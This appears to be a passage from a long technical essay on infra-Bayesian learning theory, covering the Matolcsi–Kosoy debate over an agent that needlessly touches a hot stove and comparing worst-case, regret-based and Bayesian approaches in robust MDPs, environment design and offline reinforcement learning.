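The learning guarantee covers averages over a long life, so it doesn't rule out a single burn. It is more worrying if the agent burns itself day after day because the weather is good.

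Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because it depends on a lot of good luck that none of the agent's hypotheses explains. If one of those hypotheses explains most of the luck, the unexplained part is too small to offset the burns.

### Saving up good luck

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy described a smaller model of the same problem. In each round, the agent takes action a, which loses nothing, or action b, which loses 0.1. It then sees either a good observation, which loses nothing, or a bad one, which loses 1. The agent knows nothing about what causes the observations. Action b stands in for the stove and is dominated, meaning that a does better whatever the agent observes.

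The lowest loss the agent can guarantee is 1 per round, because Murphy can make every observation bad. Suppose the observations are actually fair coin flips. Always taking a then loses 0.5 per round on average, and always taking b loses 0.6. Both losses are far below 1, so comparing them with the guarantee would not reveal a problem with either policy.

Always taking b breaks the guarantee, because it loses 1.1 per round in the worst case. But an agent can waste nearly as much without breaking it. Kosoy's example is a policy that takes b only after a good observation, which can mean only in the round right after it. Murphy would have to give up a loss of 1 to make this agent lose an extra 0.1, so he never does. The policy's worst case is therefore still 1 per round, and the maximin rule ranks it equal to always taking a. With coin flips, it loses an average of 0.55 per round.

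A more wasteful agent could keep a running total, adding 1 for each good observation and subtracting 0.1 for each use of b. It takes b whenever the total is at least 0.1. Its total loss over T rounds can never exceed T. Since one good observation offsets ten uses of b, this agent takes b in almost every round once the coin flips start producing good observations. Over 10,000 rounds, it wastes about 1,000 by taking b.

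The narrower an agent's hypotheses, the less often it can take b and still meet the guarantee. The table shows how often it could take b in the coin-flip world, depending on the highest lower limit that its hypotheses put on the chance of a good observation.

| Lowest chance of a good observation | Guaranteed loss per round | Largest long-run share of rounds with b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
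| 0.40 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Appel and Kosoy say that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will "exploit" worlds that aren't adversarial. But in the first row of the table, the agent has low regret on every hypothesis even if it takes b in nearly every round.

### Why the minimum allows dominated actions

A Bayesian agent never wastes reward this way if it knows its actions don't affect its observations and it gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. A maximin agent can still waste reward, even when it finds an exactly optimal policy. In the worst case for Kosoy's model, no good observation ever occurs, so what a policy does after one doesn't affect its minimum. Maximin therefore ranks sensible and wasteful policies equally.

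The waste can also depend on a pattern in the observations, as it did for the agent that played Y while its observations alternated. Matolcsi describes an infra-Bayesian agent that behaves the same way. Its hypotheses are intervals for the probability of a bad observation. It loses 10 for each bad observation and 1 each time it plays Y.

If a hypothesis limits the chance of a bad observation to 99%, the alternation is unlikely to last. With a discount factor of γ, the habit then adds at most

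(1 − γ²) / (1 − 0.99γ²)

to the average loss per turn, which is about 0.02 for an agent that expects to live for 10,000 turns. If the hypothesis allows a higher chance, Murphy does better by showing bad observations almost every time, for a loss of nearly 10, than by alternating, for a loss of 6. No hypothesis on the list gives the agent a reason to drop the habit. In a world that really does alternate, it loses 6 per turn when it could have lost 5.

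### Could a hypothesis limit bad luck in general?

The best remedy Matolcsi had heard was to add hypotheses such as "the stove always burns me, and everything else together loses me at most c per turn on average", for many values of c. An agent in a lucky world would then learn a low value of c, so it would no longer have a large unexplained surplus to waste.

He doubts that this works, because the hypothesis has to specify the period for the average. A hypothesis could require, for example, at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. But suppose the observations come in runs that double in length: 1 good, 2 bad, 4 good, 8 bad and so on. Good observations always make up at least a third of the total, but the runs of bad observations eventually become longer than any fixed period. If every other hypothesis on the list requires some good observations within a fixed period, only "anything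 may happen" remains true. In Kosoy's model, the agent could then take b in every round and never average a loss above about 0.77.

Averaging over the agent's whole life avoids this but creates another problem. A hypothesis would have to mention the agent's expected lifespan, but the definition of learning requires each hypothesis to stay the same as that lifespan grows. Matolcsi's example is a stove that burns the agent for half its expected life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by spending half its life getting burned, and if it never tries, it may miss a fortune. If the hypothesis were instead that the gold comes after 10,000 burns, an agent with a long enough life could test it with negligible loss per turn.

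Matolcsi concludes that the agent probably needs a broad collection of very detailed hypotheses, and he is skeptical that anyone can say which collections are realistic. Kosoy is more hopeful and considers it natural to assume that some prior is both rich and practical to compute with. She thinks a version of Solomonoff's prior with limited computing power almost qualifies, and that the obstacle is a conjecture in complexity theory that could easily fail for some variation of that prior. She also takes the success of simple deep learning algorithms across many fields as evidence that such a prior exists. This is a reasonable guess, but the success of deep learning doesn't show that its implicit assumptions would prevent the kind of waste in these examples.

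### Would a sensible algorithm touch the stove?

Kosoy's first objection to the story was that the agent would touch the stove to test the hypothesis that touching it is sometimes good, not to celebrate. An agent that never ran such tests couldn't learn. She thought the hot stove example made the behavior look sillier than it is. People who played with chemicals may have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilizers, medicines and plastics.

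Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished this kind of exploration. It had already seen the stove burn its hand many times, which would normally be enough to keep it away. It bothered him that good weather, which has nothing to do with stoves, could remove the guarantee that the agent would stay away. He said this might be unavoidable but still found it weird.

Kosoy agreed that the guarantee allows touching the stove, but she expected natural algorithms to behave better than the guarantee requires. Her example was a UCB-style (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which occasionally picks a hypothesis that fits the observations so far and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Provided that policy was reasonable, the algorithm would touch the stove only if touching it made sense under some plausible hypothesis.

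The two-action model shows how much this could help. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is that taking b after a good observation makes the next one good too. The agent tests this by taking b after good observations and stops when a bad one follows. If the observations are fair coin flips, it takes b twice on average and loses 0.2 in total. The agent with an account loses about 1,000 over the same 10,000 rounds, though both satisfy the learning guarantee.

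This example has only one superstition to test, but a rich prior contains many others, such as that b works only at night or only on the hundredth attempt. Good luck may even make some of them more convincing, which is how the false messages in Morse code could fool an infra-Bayesian agent. If Murphy were free to choose the observations, he would show only bad ones rather than use good ones to spell out a promise. So if the agent has no other hypothesis that explains the message, it will favor the one on which Murphy has to keep that promise.

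### Policies that survive a little noise

Kosoy also looked for a stricter standard that would rule out touching the stove. She called a policy "robustly optimal" for a hypothesis if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the hypothesis includes a small amount of noise. Game theorists use a similar idea, called trembling-hand equilibrium, to reject strategies that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake.

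Suppose that in 2% of rounds a fair coin, rather than Murphy, decides the observation, so good observations occur in at least 1% of rounds. In the worst case, an agent that always takes a loses 0.99 per round, while one that takes b in the round after each good observation loses 0.991. Any amount of this noise breaks the tie, so always taking a is the only robustly optimal policy if the agent knows nothing about the observations.

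Kosoy first proposed that a learning algorithm should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis. She soon withdrew the proposal because an agent can have several true hypotheses at once. Under one refinement of "anything may happen", for example, taking b after a good observation makes the next observation good. At that point, taking b loses 0.1, while taking a could lose 1, so the robustly optimal policy for the refinement includes b. If the refinement is true, "anything may happen" is also true. The robustly optimal policy for that hypothesis never includes b, so no agent can converge to both policies.

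A weaker version would require the agent to converge to a robustly optimal policy for some refinement of each true hypothesis. Taking b after good observations would then meet this requirement in every world, including those where b does nothing, because that policy is robustly optimal for one refinement of "anything may happen". This version also doesn't ensure low regret, so it would need the old guarantee alongside it. Kosoy wasn't sure how useful it would be.

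The standard works much better if the agent knows that its actions can't affect the observations, even if it knows nothing else about them. Always taking action a is then the only robustly optimal policy, and this stays true under every refinement. Expressing that knowledge formally requires a Murphy who can't see everything the agent does. Kosoy guessed that the standard would be consistent if the agent could make random choices hidden from Murphy, but that this would spoil how the theory handles problems with predictors.

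Those problems are also a reason not to ban dominated actions. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed box is dominated, since taking both always adds $1,000, but it is the better policy against a good predictor. Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent picks the optimal strategy in this problem and outperforms agents that follow classical decision theories. A ban would remove one of the theory's main attractions. Kosoy suggested that sufficiently advanced agents might treat large groups of similar agents in the same way, each expecting the others to reason as it does. In that case, they shouldn't have to avoid dominated actions.

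### Does the agent ever finish learning about the stove?

Kosoy tentatively concluded that no agent with a rich enough prior can learn once and for all that touching the stove is harmful. There will always be some hypothesis under which touching it improves the world in a way the agent hasn't noticed, so the agent has to keep checking. The exception is an agent with a perfect model of its environment, but such an agent never has unexpected luck that could confuse it.

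This is a good defense of occasional burns. A learning agent can check less and less often, so that the average loss from checking shrinks toward zero, and a Bayesian with a rich prior may run similar checks. But the defense doesn't cover the agent with the account, which takes b in nearly every round and learns nothing from it. The existing guarantee allows both behaviors, so Matolcsi's complaint about the guarantee still applies, even if Kosoy is right about how a well-designed agent would act.

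### Comparing the agent with what it could have done

Another way to rule out the waste is to change the benchmark to the best fixed action in hindsight. In the coin-flip world, that action is a, with a loss of 0.5 per round. An agent whose average regret against a shrinks to zero can't keep taking b. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits have a total regret on the order of 141, compared with the 1,000 that the agent with the account wastes.

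This benchmark suits problems with a few actions and no lasting consequences, but not the long episodes for which Appel and Kosoy rejected it. It also takes what happened as fixed, so in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always looks better in hindsight. The comparison ignores how the player's policy affects the prediction.

Where the benchmark works, an agent may be able to stay safe and still take advantage of good luck. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who always plays rock. An ordinary learning algorithm would soon switch to paper and start winning, but against a clever opponent it could lose an amount that grows with the square root of the number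 of rounds.

Müller and colleagues' algorithm starts by playing the safe strategy almost all the time and gives a tiny share of its choices to a learning algorithm. Whenever the safe strategy turns out to have done poorly compared with the alternatives, it doubles the learner's share and restarts the learner. They prove that, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the player's expected total payoff over the whole game is at most 1 below the safe strategy's. Its shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Against someone who always plays rock, its winnings therefore grow in proportion to the length of the game.

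The proof requires the safe strategy to use every move with at least some minimum probability, so it doesn't cover always taking action a in Kosoy's model. An agent that sees only the results of its own actions can't find out whether b has hidden benefits without trying it, and a fixed limit on total losses may not allow enough trials. Infra-Bayesian learning doesn't require such a strict limit, since it lets the total loss from exploration grow as long as the average loss shrinks.

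Earlier work by Ganzfried and Sandholm, which Müller and colleagues discuss, is closer to the agent with the account. Their player departs from the safe strategy to exploit an opponent, but never does worse overall than the safe strategy guarantees. It relies on "gifts", which are mistakes that give the player more than the opponent had to. An infra-Bayesian agent could therefore take useful risks, such as betting on the odd bits, with the same surplus that would let it burn its hand every day. The guarantee only limits how much of the surplus the agent may use and doesn't determine what the agent uses it for.

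### Matolcsi's verdict

Matolcsi thought the guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments were "pretty weak", but that infra-Bayesian theory was still better suited than classical learning theory to proving them. After all, in his square-free example, a single incomplete hypothesis was enough to prevent the waste.

His companion review, published in February 2023, was mostly critical. He wrote that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but few proven advantages over older models of agents. This didn't surprise him, because the problems are hard and only about two people had worked on them for a few years. He praised the theory's handling of Newcomb's problem and accepted that preparing for the worst is an important part of how people make decisions. He thought the theory was a real improvement in dealing with environments outside an agent's hypotheses,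 but the size of the improvement was unknown and he saw no clear way forward. He advised newcomers to try their own approach before learning this one. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning was so far a standard for agents to meet rather than a particular algorithm, though her work on bandits had shown that algorithms could meet it for some natural classes of hypotheses.

Researchers have since proved better regret bounds, and Aryal and colleagues have built an agent for small problems, which answers part of his complaint about the lack of results. But Appel and Kosoy's bounds still use the guaranteed value as their benchmark, so they don't restrict what an agent does when it could get more than that value.

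## How much reward have worst-case assumptions cost in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning researchers have trained worst-case agents for decades, so they can measure how much reward pessimism loses. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compares three ways to plan for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The planner simulates each candidate plan under several versions of the physics, then judges it by its worst, average or best result. Across 20 simulations, the worst-case planner generally performed worst, and its performance fell as the number of versions grew. The average-case planner came second, and the best-case planner came first or very close to it.

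The paper's hypothesis is that changing the physics also changes how easily the planner finds a good plan, so this result doesn't mean that robots should be optimistic. If most candidate plans fail under every version of the physics, one that succeeds under a single version gives the planner something to improve, but a worst-case planner scores it no better than the rest. Measured losses often combine the reward lost to caution with the effects of quirks in the algorithm.

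### When every step goes wrong at once

In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only that these probabilities lie in some set, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. This is maximin expected utility again, with the set of possible transition probabilities in place of the credal set.

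How cautious the planner becomes depends on whether the adversary can choose the probabilities at each state separately. Researchers call the set of possible probabilities "rectangular" if it allows this, because it is then a product of one set per state, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each fails with a probability between 1% and 10%.

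| Steps the adversary can set to 10% | Lowest chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 75% |
| All ten | 35% |

With a rectangular set, the planner judges the ten-step plan by the last row, where all ten steps are bad, so it prefers another plan that succeeds 60% of the time whatever happens. If each step independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the ten-step plan succeeds about 86% of the time. Its chance of success falls below 60% only if at least five steps are bad, which happens less than once in 15,000 times. All ten are bad about once in ten trillion times.

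Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed giving the adversary a budget. The planner has a best estimate for every state, and only a limited number of these estimates can be wrong. If they go wrong independently and m is the expected number of errors, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

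For example, if each of 100 days has a 5% chance of going badly, a planner can be 99% sure that no more than 13 will, but a planner with a rectangular uncertainty set prepares for all 100 to go badly.

They tested the idea on a simulated shop that can hold 20 items and sells them for 50 each. About ten customers come on an ordinary day, but during a rush 20 arrive at once. Holding n items costs 2n² a day, and turning away n customers costs 7n². The simplified figures below use these prices but leave out what the shop pays for its stock, any stock it carries over and the random variation on ordinary days.

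| Items in stock | Profit on an ordinary day | Profit on a rush day | Total for 100 days with 5 rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | −400 | 26,500 |
| 14 | 108 | 56 | 10,540 |

Stocking 14 items gives the best result on the worst day, so a planner that prepares for a rush every day stocks 14. If there are only five rushes, that planner makes 60% less than one that stocks ten. A planner that assumes at most five rushes compares the totals in the last column and stocks ten. It would also stock ten if it assumed at most 13.

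In the full simulation, Mannor and colleagues ran 100,000 trials to compare budgets for different numbers of rushes with a policy that was given the true probability of a rush. A budget close to the expected number of rushes did about as well as that policy. Ignoring rushes and preparing for one every day both did worse. With a budget, the planner doesn't need an exact probability, but it still needs a rough estimate of how common rushes are.

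### Why rectangular sets survive

Many researchers still use rectangular sets, despite how well budgets seem to work, mainly because rectangular sets make computation easier. Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve these problems, calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. With a rectangular set, the adversary's problem can also be solved one state at a time, but with a budget, damage at one state affects what the adversary can do at another.

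Mannor and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard if the adversary has to fix the bad states in advance, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. It becomes manageable if the adversary can choose along the way and the planner sees each choice. The planner then treats the adversary's remaining budget as part of the state and works backwards from the last day. This version is slightly more pessimistic, because an adversary that can spoil only one of two possible next states can wait to see which one the planner reaches.

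Another approach assumes that the transition probabilities at different states depend on a few shared causes. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, let the adversary choose each cause separately, but not each state. They proved that a planner can solve this problem efficiently. In two numerical examples, their policy outperformed one based on a rectangular set, both in the worst case and when the original estimates were right.

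Accounting for shared causes doesn't always make a planner less cautious, though. In the ten-step example, if bad weather makes every step fail 10% of the time, the worst-case chance of success is still 35%. If the cause is instead a wind that helps on five steps and hinders on the other five, so that the failure rates in the two groups always add up to 11%, the worst-case chance of success rises to 56%, because the adversary can't give all ten steps a 10% failure rate at once.

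Since then, researchers have learned to solve more of these problems, but the general case remains hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) presents what it calls the first complete method for non-rectangular sets that is guaranteed to find the best policy. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a family of sets in which some states share causes while the adversary treats others separately. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that outside the rectangular case, planners can't use the step-by-step updates that normally converge on the answer. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that without restrictions on the set, even approximating the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard.

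Real evidence rarely produces a rectangular set. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that when all the probabilities are estimated together, the set that fits the data is naturally non-rectangular. The best policy may then depend on past events as well as the current state, whereas with a rectangular set the current state is enough. Grand-Clément's introductory notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), treat rectangularity as the minimal assumption for dynamic programming and list the lightning model among the special cases that don't satisfy it.

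So researchers in this field adopt some of their pessimism because it makes the problem solvable, not because they believe in such a powerful adversary. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be too pessimistic in the same way when Murphy can choose afresh in every round. For example, the hypothesis that each day may or may not be a rush allows 100 rushes in 100 days. To rule this out, the agent needs a hypothesis that limits the total number of rushes, which is harder to plan with.

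### Mazes with no way out

Agents that train in simulation usually learn only what their training environments require. One way to make them more robust is to have another program design the environments and to reward that program when the agent does badly. In a maze, the program does best by walling off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, so it can't learn anything. A chess player who knows only that the next position will be valid has the same problem, because every move has the same worst case.

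*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) solved this by training a second agent. The designer program's reward is now the second agent's reward minus the first agent's, which estimates the first agent's regret. The rewards below are invented.

| Maze | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
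| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Corridor with one turn | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A designer that minimizes the first agent's reward builds the solid walls, while one that maximizes the difference builds the corridor. Once the first agent can handle corridors, the difference disappears and the designer has to build a harder maze. The mazes therefore get harder as the agent improves, but they remain solvable.

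Dennis and colleagues compared this method with pure worst-case training and with domain randomization, which places the obstacles at random and trains the agent to do well on average. They then tested the agents on unseen mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Test | Trained on regret | Trained on the worst case | Trained on random mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% solved | 10% | 0% |
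| Maze | 18% solved | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case agent did badly in this experiment, but the agent trained on an average did no better. Randomly placed obstacles almost never form long corridors, so the second agent had almost no practice with them. The experiment is good evidence for training on regret, but it doesn't show that training on an average beats training on the worst case.

In another test, the adversary twisted the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues at first limited the adversary to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. The worst-case adversary could then make hopping impossible, and it kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. That robot also performed poorly when its mass and the friction of the ground changed, and worse than the robot trained on regret. Researchers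 who still use worst-case training generally keep the adversary weak. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a collection of standard methods, includes one in which the adversary can push the robot only with limited force.

The paper also proves a result for problems where every outcome clearly counts as a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the two is larger than the differences within each. If some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, minimax regret will pick such a policy, but maximin might not. For example, suppose that finding the goal is worth 1, searching in vain is worth 0, and standing still is worth 0.1 because it saves energy. If even one possible maze has no way to the goal, searching is worth 0 in the worst case, while standing still is always worth 0.1. A maximin agent with a single hypothesis that covers all the mazes therefore stands still in every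 one of them.

### What happened to regret

Regret has since become the usual target in this field, according to *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025). Nobody can calculate it exactly during training without already knowing the best policy, so the second agent serves as a substitute. If the second agent stops improving, the difference between the two agents' rewards no longer shows what the first has left to learn. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simpler failure, in which neither agent ever solves a task. Both score zero, so the designer can't tell a hard task from an impossible one and does no better than random.

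Other methods save environments in which the agent seems to have high regret and replay them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that the two-agent method needed several fixes to match these replay methods. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), Monette, Letcher and colleagues developed a version that provably converges, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

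Replay's advantage over random training can be large, but it isn't reliable. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) tests agents on hand-designed mazes and compares two ways of pairing mazes with tasks during training. On one maze with a red key, under one pairing, agents trained with replay succeeded in 62% of attempts and randomly trained agents in 6%. Under the other pairing, the rates were 20% with replay and 28% with random training. On most of the largest mazes, every method scored close to zero. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that the usual estimates of regret fail to identify the challenging environments and get worse at it as environments grow, and it introduces an estimate that works better.

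Minimax regret also has a problem similar to Matolcsi's complaint about the hot stove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes that many policies can have the same largest regret but perform very differently in ordinary environments. The largest regret may come from a rare event, and once a policy handles that event as well as possible, doing better elsewhere doesn't lower its largest regret.

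### Averaging over too much

Training for average performance can also make an agent timid. A robot trained on floors ranging from ice to sandpaper may learn to shuffle because shuffling works reasonably well on all of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training across very different conditions can make a robot cautious even under the conditions it was designed for. It recommends first measuring the robot as accurately as practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain.

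*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared simulated robots trained without randomization to ones trained with four increasingly broad randomization ranges. A narrow range often helped when the test conditions were close to the original ones, but broader ranges sometimes reduced the gain. The best range depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

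The agent in these tests doesn't optimize for the worst case, so its caution comes only from the breadth of the possibilities. A policy without memory has to compromise by using the same gait on floors that look alike, while a robot that could recognize the floor after a few steps wouldn't. A worst-case agent would be even more cautious over the same range. Comparisons of the two agents should therefore give both the same set of possibilities and the same ability to adapt, but many don't.

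### Learning from someone else's record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent can't practise and has to learn from a fixed record of what someone else did. The record might contain thousands of trips along a city's main roads but only a few along its side streets. Most methods penalize whatever the record doesn't cover well, so the agent keeps to the main roads. The penalty acts as a softer form of worst-case reasoning over all the models that fit the data.

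*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests the alternative of averaging over plausible models. Its first example has two slot machines and data on only one of them, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty plays that machine forever, because it has no data about the other. The Bayesian agent, which averages over models, tries the unknown machine and then settles on whichever seems better.

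Suppose each agent gets 100 plays. The second agent plays the unknown machine ten times and stays with it only if it wins at least six.

| Chance that the unknown machine pays | Expected total with the penalty | Expected total with the ten-play trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 47 |
| 80% | 50 | 79 |

The trial loses about 3 if the machine is bad and gains about 29 if it is good. An infra-Bayesian agent could run a similar trial, as it did with the odd bits, if it had a hypothesis in which the second machine gives high rewards.

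### What 33 datasets showed

Ni and colleagues then built a full-scale Bayesian agent called NEUBAY and tested it on 33 datasets of simulated robots. It trains 100 models of the environment on the data and learns a policy that does well on average across them. The policy has memory, so it can adjust its actions as new observations show which models fit. The scores below are averages on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The last column gives the score of the best pessimistic method that also learns a model of the environment.

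| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The pessimistic methods score higher in all four rows. NEUBAY still set new records on seven individual datasets, though only three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets of poor behavior, 5 of 7 datasets of mediocre behavior that covered a moderate range of situations, and only 3 of 15 datasets of mediocre behavior that covered a narrow range.

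These methods differ in many ways besides pessimism, so a better test adds a penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. The Adroit and AntMaze columns in the next table omit the datasets on which the agent scored zero.

| Strength of the penalty | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
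| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The strongest penalty lowered the score by 28% on D4RL locomotion and 34% on NeoRL locomotion. A weak penalty barely changed the D4RL score and lowered the NeoRL score by a few points. In AntMaze, even the weakest penalty was disastrous. These are probably the best available estimates of how much pessimism reduces reward, but they may be somewhat too high. Ni and colleagues chose the agent's other settings because they worked well without a penalty, and a penalized agent might have done better with different ones.

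Averaging over too few models can also lower the score. When NEUBAY used five models instead of 100, its score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 65.9, a bigger loss than from a penalty of strength 1.

### Where the pessimists win

A penalty helped much more on some datasets than the averages suggest. On a dataset of mediocre behavior by a hopping robot, the right penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. On another, of random behavior, it raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, a new record. The score for a robot hand that learned to turn a pen from human demonstrations rose from 20.8 to 35.9. Each dataset needed a different penalty, which nobody could have identified from the data alone. The researchers found the best settings by testing the agents in the real environment, as is common in this field, but someone who has only a fixed dataset can't do that.

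Pessimism probably helps here because the agent's estimates are too optimistic. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0.5, but the agent's estimates are off by up to 0.2 in either direction. It will pick the action with the highest estimate, perhaps 0.7, and receive only 0.5. This overestimate grows as the agent compares more actions. A penalty on untried actions reduces the error even if the environment contains no danger.

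NEUBAY instead simulates hundreds of steps ahead and relies less on its estimate of everything that comes afterwards. It ends a simulated run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. With a stricter limit, which cut the runs short, its average score on D4RL locomotion fell to 22.5 because its estimates became far too high. So even the Bayesian agent limits how far it simulates into unfamiliar states, though without treating those states as bad.

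Ni and colleagues suggest that the problem with narrow datasets may be how the agent represents its uncertainty. If all 100 models make the same mistake about an action that never appears in the data, averaging over them can't correct it. Ni and colleagues recommend averaging when the data are poor or moderately varied and the agent can adapt once it is in use, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters most.

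### Is it pessimism or a lack of memory?

Earlier work made the case against pessimism look stronger than it was. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and a picture that shows which. An agent that misreads the picture tries a locked door. If its policy depends only on what it currently sees, it will keep trying that door forever because nothing in the room has changed, whereas an agent that remembers its failure will try another.

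But a worst-case agent with memory would also try another door, since that plan guarantees it will eventually get out. The agent gets stuck because it can't remember, not because it plans for the worst case. Ghosh and colleagues compared adaptive agents with pessimistic ones that couldn't adapt, so their results reflect both the pessimism and the inability to adapt.

Those results were also modest. After training on 1,000 mazes from a computer game, the adaptive agent solved 79% of new mazes and the pessimistic one solved 75%. With only 200 training mazes, they solved 31% and 23%. A third agent, which ignored its uncertainty, did about as well as the pessimistic one in both cases. On five of the robot datasets that Ni and colleagues later used, the adaptive agent beat its closest pessimistic rival on four, by at most about 4 points. Ghosh and colleagues called the improvement "relatively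 minor" and thought this was because these datasets don't leave several clearly different possibilities open.

The penalty experiments with NEUBAY are more informative because the agent keeps its memory throughout. When Ni and colleagues removed the memory and kept the average, the score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and from 43.2 to 1.3 in AntMaze, but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL locomotion. Memory and averaging therefore both matter, but how much depends on the task.

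*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an agent that will keep interacting with the world after training should be trained to stay flexible enough to learn more. Removing all uncertainty in advance to make it robust immediately would waste that opportunity. The argument is much weaker for an agent that gets only one attempt.

### Unknown settings and missing features

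Nearly all of these adversaries change the settings of an existing model. The shop's designers knew that there might be rushes and how many customers they would bring. The maze program could move walls but couldn't add a new kind of obstacle. The dispute about infra-Bayesianism concerns features missing from the model, such as a flood in the stockroom. A Bayesian shopkeeper who averages over different numbers of rushes is no better prepared for a flood than one who expects a rush every day.

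Averaging is also easier when someone has supplied a sensible range. In the simulations, the designers choose what can vary and by how much, so the average usually includes something close to the test conditions. An agent smaller than its world has no one to choose that range. Offline learning is closer to the disputed case, because the data may contain nothing about an action. But even there, the agent knows which actions exist, and its models still make some prediction about each of them.

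The worst-case agents in these experiments are also cruder than the one Kosoy and Appel describe. Most take a single minimum or apply a uniform penalty, and have no prior over narrower hypotheses. Their losses are closer to those of an infra-Bayesian agent with only one loose hypothesis. An agent that gave some weight to "the second machine pays well" or "rushes are rare" might avoid most of these losses.

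A fairer test would hide part of the environment from both agents. For example, a rival shop could open and close without appearing in either agent's model, and its effect on customers could change over time. The infra-Bayesian agent would leave that effect unspecified in some of its hypotheses, while the Bayesian agent would have to explain it with the variables in its model. Experimenters could then vary whether the rival responds to the agent's prices or ignores them.

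## Is pessimism justified where mistakes cannot be undone?

In most of those simulations, an agent that fell over or got lost could start again in the next episode, which makes caution look wasteful. The case for caution is much stronger when a mistake is permanent.

Matolcsi gives an example of a trap, an action whose bad consequences nobody can undo. In one of two environments, choosing action X on the first turn leads to the smallest possible loss forever, and choosing anything else leads to the largest. In the other environment, these outcomes are swapped. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 per turn and a policy picks X with probability p. Its average regret is 1 − p where X is right and p where X is wrong, so it must be at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. A longer life doesn't help, because the agent can find out which environment it is in only by making the choice.

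Bayesian and infra-Bayesian learning theory both avoid this problem by studying hypothesis classes without such traps. Matolcsi considers this a serious limitation, since the real world is full of traps, most obviously death. An infra-Bayesian agent that gives 0.6 weight to the environment where X is right will choose X and accept a 40% chance of ruin, just as a Bayesian would. Taking a single minimum over both environments is no better, because it makes the agent toss a coin. Pessimism helps only when the agent has another option, such as asking someone who already knows the answer.

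### A button that might be fatal

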